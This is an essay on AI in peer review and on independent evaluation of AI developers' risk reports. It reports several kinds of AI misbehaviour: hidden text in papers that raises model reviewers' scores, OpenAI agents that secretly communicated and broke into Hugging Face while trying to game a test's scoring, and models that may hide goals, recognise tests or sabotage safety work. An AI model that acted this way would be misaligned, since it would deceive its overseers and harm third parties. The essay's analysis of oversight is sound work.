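Human reviewers may do much worse. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw. The two results aren't directly comparable because the flaws were different, and errors written by an AI model may be unusually easy for another model to spot.

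AI reviewers also find real mistakes. According to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a Google tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the conference's 2026 deadline. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, ran a similar trial. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4% of authors with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Alignment theory could benefit too, since one of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's papers reached its outside reviewers with gaps in its main proof.

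The AAAI detection rates don't show how often the system raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and the system flags 64% of those along with 20% of the sound papers. It would flag 64 flawed papers and 180 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be right. That error rate is tolerable if an expert can check each warning in a few minutes, but not if a journal rejects papers because of the warnings.

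### Improving a human's review

In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran a randomised trial of AI feedback to reviewers for its 2025 conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system from five linked copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could privately suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point to a passage in the paper that answered the reviewer's question, or flag an unprofessional remark. They designed it not to add new criticisms.

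The trial randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used another 22,364 as a control group. Of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, 26.6% changed, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out selected reviews that needed no feedback or for which the system failed to produce any. If those are counted as unchanged, 22.4% of all selected reviews changed, still more than twice the control group's rate.

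Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of the pairs. Thakkar and colleagues had picked those pairs from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe the average review. Among all reviewers selected to receive feedback, it added only about 14 words per review.

Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that chance could explain. The feedback made some reviews clearer, which helps authors. But a clearer review can still be wrong, and the trial didn't measure whether the reviews were correct.

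### Predicting experts' scores

The Unjournal has compared its paid experts' ratings with those of AI models. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 60 economics and social science papers to GPT-5 Pro, along with the instructions The Unjournal gives its evaluators. The model had one attempt at each paper. Like the experts, it rated seven qualities on a percentile scale and wrote a critique.

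GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with a human evaluator's at least as well as two human evaluators' rankings agreed with each other. But its ratings were bunched together, and its critiques varied in how many of the experts' main concerns they mentioned. Bunching hardly affects a ranking, but it matters a lot to a funder with a fixed cutoff. For example, if a model puts every paper between the 70th and 80th percentiles, a funder that requires the 85th will reject them all.

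The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, so the model may have seen some of them in training. To rule this out, Klotzbücher and colleagues suggest testing models on papers that The Unjournal has not yet evaluated.

### Why matching human scores proves little

The larger problem is that human reviewers often disagree, so matching their agreement with each other is a low bar. A model could clear it without judging what matters. Suppose a human score has three independent parts: 20% of its variation comes from how sound the paper is, 20% from how polished it looks, and 60% from the reviewer's personal opinion. Two reviewers share the first two parts, so their scores have a correlation of:

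0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40

Now take a model that measures polish perfectly and ignores soundness. Its correlation with a human reviewer is:

√0.20 ≈ 0.45

The model agrees with a reviewer more closely than a second reviewer does, yet it would give top marks to a beautifully written paper with a false theorem. A model that perfectly measured soundness and nothing else would also score 0.45. A journal therefore can't tell which of the two models it is using by comparing the model's scores with human scores.

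Organisers can test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, because they then know what the reviewers should find. A good test would use errors written by specialists, include unaltered papers to count false alarms, and give the same papers to human reviewers for comparison. It would still cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

Later replication avoids that limit. Before another team repeats a study, an AI reviewer could record how likely each finding is to replicate, and organisers could then compare the forecasts with the results. The closest published evidence favours people. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) lists a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which AI-assisted teams assessed the reproducibility of social science better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams of humans working alone. Replication is slow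 and of little use for judging a conceptual argument, so journals will need both kinds of test.

### Deciding what to accept

ICML 2026 randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the people overseeing the reviews rated them slightly higher.

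In an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a forbidden use. The trial therefore measured the effect of the policies, not of AI assistance. The policies could also have changed which papers were accepted even though acceptance rates were equal, much as two NeurIPS committees accepted similar numbers of papers but often disagreed about which ones.

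NeurIPS designed a 2026 trial that should show more about how reviewers use AI tools. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work alone, with a language model, or with a model and structured guidance, and it records every exchange with the model. The people who grade the reviews don't know which reviewers had help.

Allen-Zhu and Xu propose giving AI more authority by having authors and reviewers argue their cases to an AI arbitrator. They reason that following an argument between two sides is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. Their evidence includes experiments on one real ICLR rejection, which is far too little to justify handing decisions to AI. The idea is more promising for factual disputes, such as whether a proof covers a particular case, than for disagreements about importance.

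### Deceiving an automated reviewer

An author can hide text in a paper so that human readers don't see it but a language model still processes it. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite simulated reviews in which such text raised the scores that models gave. ICML also hid instructions in submissions, and used them to catch several hundred reviews by people who had broken its policy by giving papers to a language model.

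Journals can remove hidden text before a model reads the paper. They will find it harder to stop authors from revising a paper until an AI reviewer rates it highly, because that looks like ordinary editing. Some of these changes will improve the paper, and others will only raise its AI rating. Journals can limit the damage by using a different system from the one authors use and by never letting an AI score decide the outcome.

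### Good engineering, rejected papers

AI reviewers also matter to attempts to automate research, because an AI agent working alone needs some way to tell whether its results are good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

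The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that the evidence didn't support, and writing that was hard to follow. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests and made less interesting claims instead. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

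The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. But it mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

This doesn't establish that the AI reviewer had good judgement. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human graders may also have been harsher because they had their own answers to the same questions and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the tiny sample and the core team's known scepticism about runaway AI progress. They plan to test more papers and stronger models.

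### More papers, no more experts

Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, so running the model cost under $1,500 per paper, excluding the experiments. That is less than half of what the Alignment Journal's founders expected to pay reviewers per paper. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because the original authors' grading took days.

Submissions are already rising fast. ICML received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, although growth in the field accounts for some of the increase. At the journal *Organization Science*, submissions rose by 42%. Dase and colleagues report that its editors invited revisions of only 3.2% of papers whose text was more than 70% AI-written, apparently without knowing how the papers were written. At a NeurIPS track for position papers, detection software found signs of substantial AI writing throughout 273 of 969 submissions.

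When a polished paper took months to write, polish was some evidence that the author had worked hard on the research. It is much weaker evidence now, so reviewers have to read more of each paper to judge its quality. If a field has only 20 specialists and submissions triple, each paper gets a third as much attention unless something screens out the weak ones before the specialists read them. AI checks can remove papers with obvious errors, but the rest will still compete for the same 20 specialists' time.

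### The Alignment Journal's tools

Besides finding reviewers, the Alignment Journal plans to use AI to screen submissions. At first, the system would give an editor a list of serious problems that a person can quickly verify, such as a mathematical mistake or an unreliable inference. If it proves accurate, it could return a paper to its authors before an editor sees it. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problem.

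Letting authors resubmit is a sensible protection, since even a fairly accurate system could flag more sound papers than flawed ones. The journal should also have editors read a random sample of the returned papers. Otherwise it won't learn about authors who gave up after a false alarm.

The journal also plans to buy specialised AI reports, at about $30 each, and show them to reviewers only after they have submitted their own reviews. This prevents the AI reports from influencing their first impressions. It also gives the journal a cheap way to test the AI reports, by counting the valid problems each one adds to those the reviewers found.

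Reviewers may still have used AI for their first report. The draft policy lets everyone use AI, holds them responsible for what they write, and requires reviewers to disclose their use by ticking a box. The tick doesn't show whether two reviewers asked the same model the same question, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems. The journal could ask reviewers which model they used and for what.

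Later, it may try private feedback on draft reviews, as ICLR did, and AI arbitration. With few submissions, its editors could check the AI's work by hand, which a large conference can't do.

### Using AI to judge research on AI

Alignment research raises a difficulty that economics doesn't. Suppose a paper claims that a new test can detect when a model is hiding its abilities, and a journal uses a model to look for flaws in the paper. If that model would hide its own abilities, it might also fail to report a weakness it found in the test. It might also simply miss the weakness because it shares the blind spots of the models the researchers studied.

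AI reviewing also raises commercial conflicts of interest. OpenAI donated the computing credits for AAAI's pilot, and Google built the tool that ICML offered its authors. Both companies sell models that researchers are trying to assess for safety, though their involvement doesn't suggest that the reviews were biased.

A journal could test an AI reviewer for bias by planting equally serious errors in papers that conclude a model is safe and papers that conclude it is dangerous, then comparing how many the reviewer catches in each group. With about 150 errors per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 75% to 60%. That is feasible, since AAAI's benchmark used 783 errors. The result would be less reassuring if the model could detect that it was being tested, and Kirgis and colleagues say that hiding a test from capable models is increasingly infeasible.

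Using models from several developers would help if their errors were independent, but the models may have learned from much of the same text. It is safer to rely on an AI reviewer only for criticisms that people can verify. A mathematician can check a counterexample to a theorem without trusting the model that produced it, but an editor has no similar way to check a model's report that it found nothing wrong, and should still send the paper to a human expert.

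## Who checks AI developers' own risk assessments?

A journal can send a paper on AI safety to an outside expert, but much of the evidence about a new model's dangers stays inside the company that built it and never appears in a paper. Some developers publish risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how much danger their models pose. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's reports and part of a third. In October 2026, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic.

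Anthropic makes its case and outsiders criticise it, as when a drug company deals with NICE, but Anthropic decides for itself what to do about the criticism.

### A practice run

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the company's first report of this kind, written as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report assesses the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models could do this, such as undermining safety research or poisoning their successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

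Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument in its sabotage risk report and on its planned redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared the full text, an internal review and sample data from its safety tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. To test the answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published its review.

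The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic checks that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning is weaker evidence if training has pushed the model to make it look innocent. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who only read the report or only tested the models would probably have missed this.

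METR had to take some other answers on trust. For instance, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training from one model to the next.

METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raises three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic dealt with the others. METR's main remaining worry was that a model could have harmful aims, or recognise a test, without putting either in writing. METR thought this was unlikely to be dangerous in models as limited as Opus 4, but that argument gets weaker as models improve.

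METR also compared the full report with the public version and found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some evidence it had withheld about the differences between models. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing.

### Sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the full text and another internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* objects to much more of the reasoning.

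Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6's goals came largely from tests with invented scenarios, and METR expected models could recognise them as artificial. Anthropic's assessment had also missed some minor kinds of misbehaviour. METR was therefore "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the assessment.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three originally said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After contacting those five, Anthropic counted them all as saying no and reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this.

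The same survey was also the main evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic worried that AI able to do research by itself could speed up the development of dangerous technology. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level AI researcher's job, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

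For this review, Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of its conversations with the five employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems:

- The lowest answer anyone could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and one heading mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see".
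- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.
- One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the person as saying no.

Anthropic would have reported the same result if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, because the lowest answer included 40%. A survey like that can't show that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard to change their answers, though it saw only the summaries.

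The argument also had a gap that a better survey would not have fixed. If AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the research direction, that would fall short of full automation, but METR thought it could still greatly speed up AI progress and create the same dangers.

METR concluded that the section's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic from that evidence alone. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating research in a dangerous field. Its March review had also relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

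That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model, because the evidence came from the release. It is also weak evidence about the next model. By the time METR reviewed the section on automated research, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the section nor the review covered.

### What Anthropic changed and what it could block

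Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report within a week of receiving METR's draft. In response, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR kept its two major objections in its review of the revised version. After reviewing the section on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey.

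In both cases, METR published reviews of the original text and of the revised or expected version, and it recommends that readers start with the original. This is a good rule, because a review of only the final version would not show how many mistakes the company made before outsiders looked.

Anthropic removed five passages from the public report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without informing the public much more about the risk, though it believed the company could safely have released part of one passage. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the other information it gave METR in private answers. From one of those answers, METR learned that an experiment in the report had methodological problems. The model had probably done worse at a worrying task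 than Anthropic had reported, which slightly reassured METR about the model but made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

Anthropic also had a general right to veto both 2026 reviews but did not use it. The only change METR made for confidentiality was to reword one minor criticism. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared, though they would not have known why. METR says it wants companies to be able to redact future reviews but not veto them.

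### Checking an argument or building one

In all three reviews, Anthropic had chosen the dangers to consider and most of the evidence. A reviewer in that position can show that an argument is weak but may not be able to say how large the risk is, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study. To build an independent argument, the reviewers would have to decide for themselves how the models might cause harm and collect their own evidence.

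A reviewer's agreement is worth less when the company controls the evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company is wrong to call a risk low, and the reviewers never object to a correct conclusion. If the company's evidence would let them catch half of the wrong conclusions, their agreement lowers the chance of a mistake to about 2.6%:

chance the company is still wrong = (0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026

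If they had enough access to catch nine in ten, it would fall to about 0.5%.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was broader, covering several companies over February and March. It documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The report also concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the systems that monitor them, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). A report on several companies can also reveal shared problems that a review of one company's argument can't.

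Such assessments go out of date quickly. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned on two, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable".

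METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat, rather than trying to steal the answers. The investigation was more independent than the reviews of Anthropic's reports, because the investigators analysed the raw records themselves and didn't see OpenAI's own report until it was published.

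But OpenAI decided which dates the reviewers would cover, and their agreement with the company limited them to the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, says the reviewers could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, or whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were good enough. They also had to leave out similar behaviour during training since May and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Anyone judging whether OpenAI could prevent another attack would need to know about these things.

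OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It let the investigators publish 30 extracts of the agents' exact reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. One reader on LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US transport safety board has after a crash.

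### Evaluators move in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

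Embedding evaluators should help them notice problems earlier. Outsiders have often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models might secretly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An evaluator can't examine those procedures by questioning a finished model.

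Anthropic announced on 15 October that the METR team had started work. The company gave the six evaluators laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design details because it fears leaks, as the evaluators may also work with other companies, but generally tries to share them when the need is strong enough. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

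Anthropic can't veto what METR's team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle group of evaluators sees more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission.

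OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each organisation access to some internal resources, depending on the assessment, rather than the general access its employees have.

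METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing claims, including the claim that training did not encourage models to work against OpenAI. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

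Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an audit.

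The table compares who controls what in four of these arrangements.

| | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports | Anthropic's own claims | Unpublished evidence and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| Hugging Face investigation | Agents' behaviour, on dates OpenAI chose | Messages, transcripts and staff | OpenAI could redact any non-public findings |
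| METR inside Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's, with some exclusions | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Four claims about models working against the company | Selected models, data, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

By December 2026, both companies had begun to act on their pledges, and Anthropic had gone further. It is too early to judge the results. Apollo's four-month assessment, for example, can't finish before March 2027 if it began when OpenAI signed the agreement.

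### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything they show an evaluator. Some of it could help people misuse AI or let competitors copy their training methods. Confidentiality may also encourage candour, as at NICE. Anthropic told METR privately about the training pressure and the faulty experiment. METR thought the redactions in Anthropic's reports were reasonable, which is some evidence that the company was not using secrecy to hide bad news.

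There are also good reasons to let companies choose their evaluators. Few organisations can judge these models, and a company is more likely to open its records to people it trusts. But the evaluators then depend on the company's goodwill. METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, so it is more independent than the pollution auditors in Gujarat, whose clients hired and paid them. But it does accept free use of the companies' models, about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, and it needs the companies to invite it back.

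METR acknowledges in its report on the Hugging Face attack that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader can't tell which criticisms would have been sharper if it had been able to investigate without an invitation.

Someone other than the company's managers could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and should at least do so next time. A review commissioned by the trust could still be confidential, but Anthropic's managers would have less influence over who did it and what it covered.

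Six people also can't look at everything. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* warned that METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. The team may do better to examine a few questions thoroughly and say which ones it left out. It could also pick some incidents and documents at random, so that its sample didn't depend on what Anthropic's staff thought to mention.

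### Publishing is not stopping

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, although it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a government with legal power over the bank. METR can publish an alarming report, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on such decisions.

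Publicity gives evaluators some influence, because a company that ignored a clear warning would have to explain itself to customers and governments. But the warning has to come in time. METR's pilot review took ten weeks, and its review of the section on automated research took about seven weeks just to reach Anthropic in final form. A company could promise not to release a model until its evaluators had reported, much as Congress withheld construction money for the Kansas animal disease laboratory until reviewers had finished. That would give the company a reason to answer questions quickly without giving the evaluators a veto. It would also put pressure on the evaluators to finish, so they would need to be free to say that they had run out of time.

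The pledges and the accord are voluntary, so companies could back out when the findings become embarrassing or a competitor pulls ahead. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be harder to abandon. But annual audits are infrequent for an industry that can release several important models in a year, and the false reports in Gujarat showed that auditing rules don't guarantee honest audits. The quality of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone checks their work.
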